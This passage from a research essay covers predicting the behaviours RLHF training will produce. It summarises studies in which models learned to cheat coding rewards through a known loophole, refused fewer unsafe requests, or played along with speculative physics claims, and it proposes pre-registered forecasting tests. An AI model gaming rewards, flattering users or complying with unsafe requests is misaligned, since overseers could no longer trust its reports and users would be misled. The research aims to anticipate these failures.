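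Public funding has begun to support research on related questions. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announces the first grants from a £27 million programme, chosen from more than 800 applications, and describes three of them. One, led by Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, aims to make training outcomes more predictable by using an optimizer whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. Another, by the economists Dirk Bergemann, Stephen Morris and colleagues, models how an AI system adapts to its users' preferences over time. The third concerns an AI system designed to be easy to inspect. None of these descriptions mentions predicting which of raters' weaknesses a model will find.

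In the closest published work, Bhalla and colleagues used a public preference dataset to predict how training on it would change a model, then trained one to check. They identified groups of internal features that were more active in preferred responses than in rejected ones, and expected training to strengthen them. For features measured across the whole dataset, the predictions explained about 90 per cent of the variation in how much each one changed. They explained 58 per cent for behaviours tied to particular kinds of prompt, some of which made up only about 0.1 per cent of the data.

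Some predictions of specific, unwelcome behaviour were correct. The data favoured complying with unsafe requests, and the trained model refused fewer of them. It also became more likely to play along with speculative physics theories. General sycophancy, which was already high before training and had little support in the data, hardly changed.

This is good evidence that preference data can predict the direction of many changes and their relative size. But the researchers used direct preference optimization, which learns from recorded responses and does not search for new ones. Reinforcement learning can reward a trick that appears nowhere in the data, as it did with the false grasp. The method also cannot distinguish a human weakness from a sound preference. In describing the test, the researchers do not mention registering the predictions in advance.

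The timing of exploits can also be forecast, at least for automated rewards. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied models that learn to cheat on coding problems through a known loophole, and tried to predict the training step at which half of the attempts would be cheating. They fitted a simulator to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, then used it to predict that step for eight planned ways of training a model with 4 billion parameters. The typical error was 11.3 per cent, compared with 23.5 per cent for an estimate based on carrying out each plan five times.

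Deng and colleagues also found that a model that cheated more at the start did not always reach the halfway point sooner. The learning rate, the order of the problems, the number of attempts per problem and luck all mattered too. A forecast for RLHF that used only the starting rate, the reward gap and β would leave these out. Their simulator needs earlier runs in which the exploit has already appeared, so it can predict when a known exploit will take over but not which unknown exploit will.

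Two studies described earlier registered predictions, but neither did so before training. Naboulsi tested models that developers had already trained, and Milli and colleagues audited a ranking algorithm that was already running. In a full test, forecasters would register predictions before a new round of training on human ratings. They would see only the base policy and a sample of comparisons, then publish a short ranked list of behaviours with the expected direction and size of each change. After training, other researchers who had not seen the list would describe how the model had changed, so that they could not fit their descriptions to the predictions.
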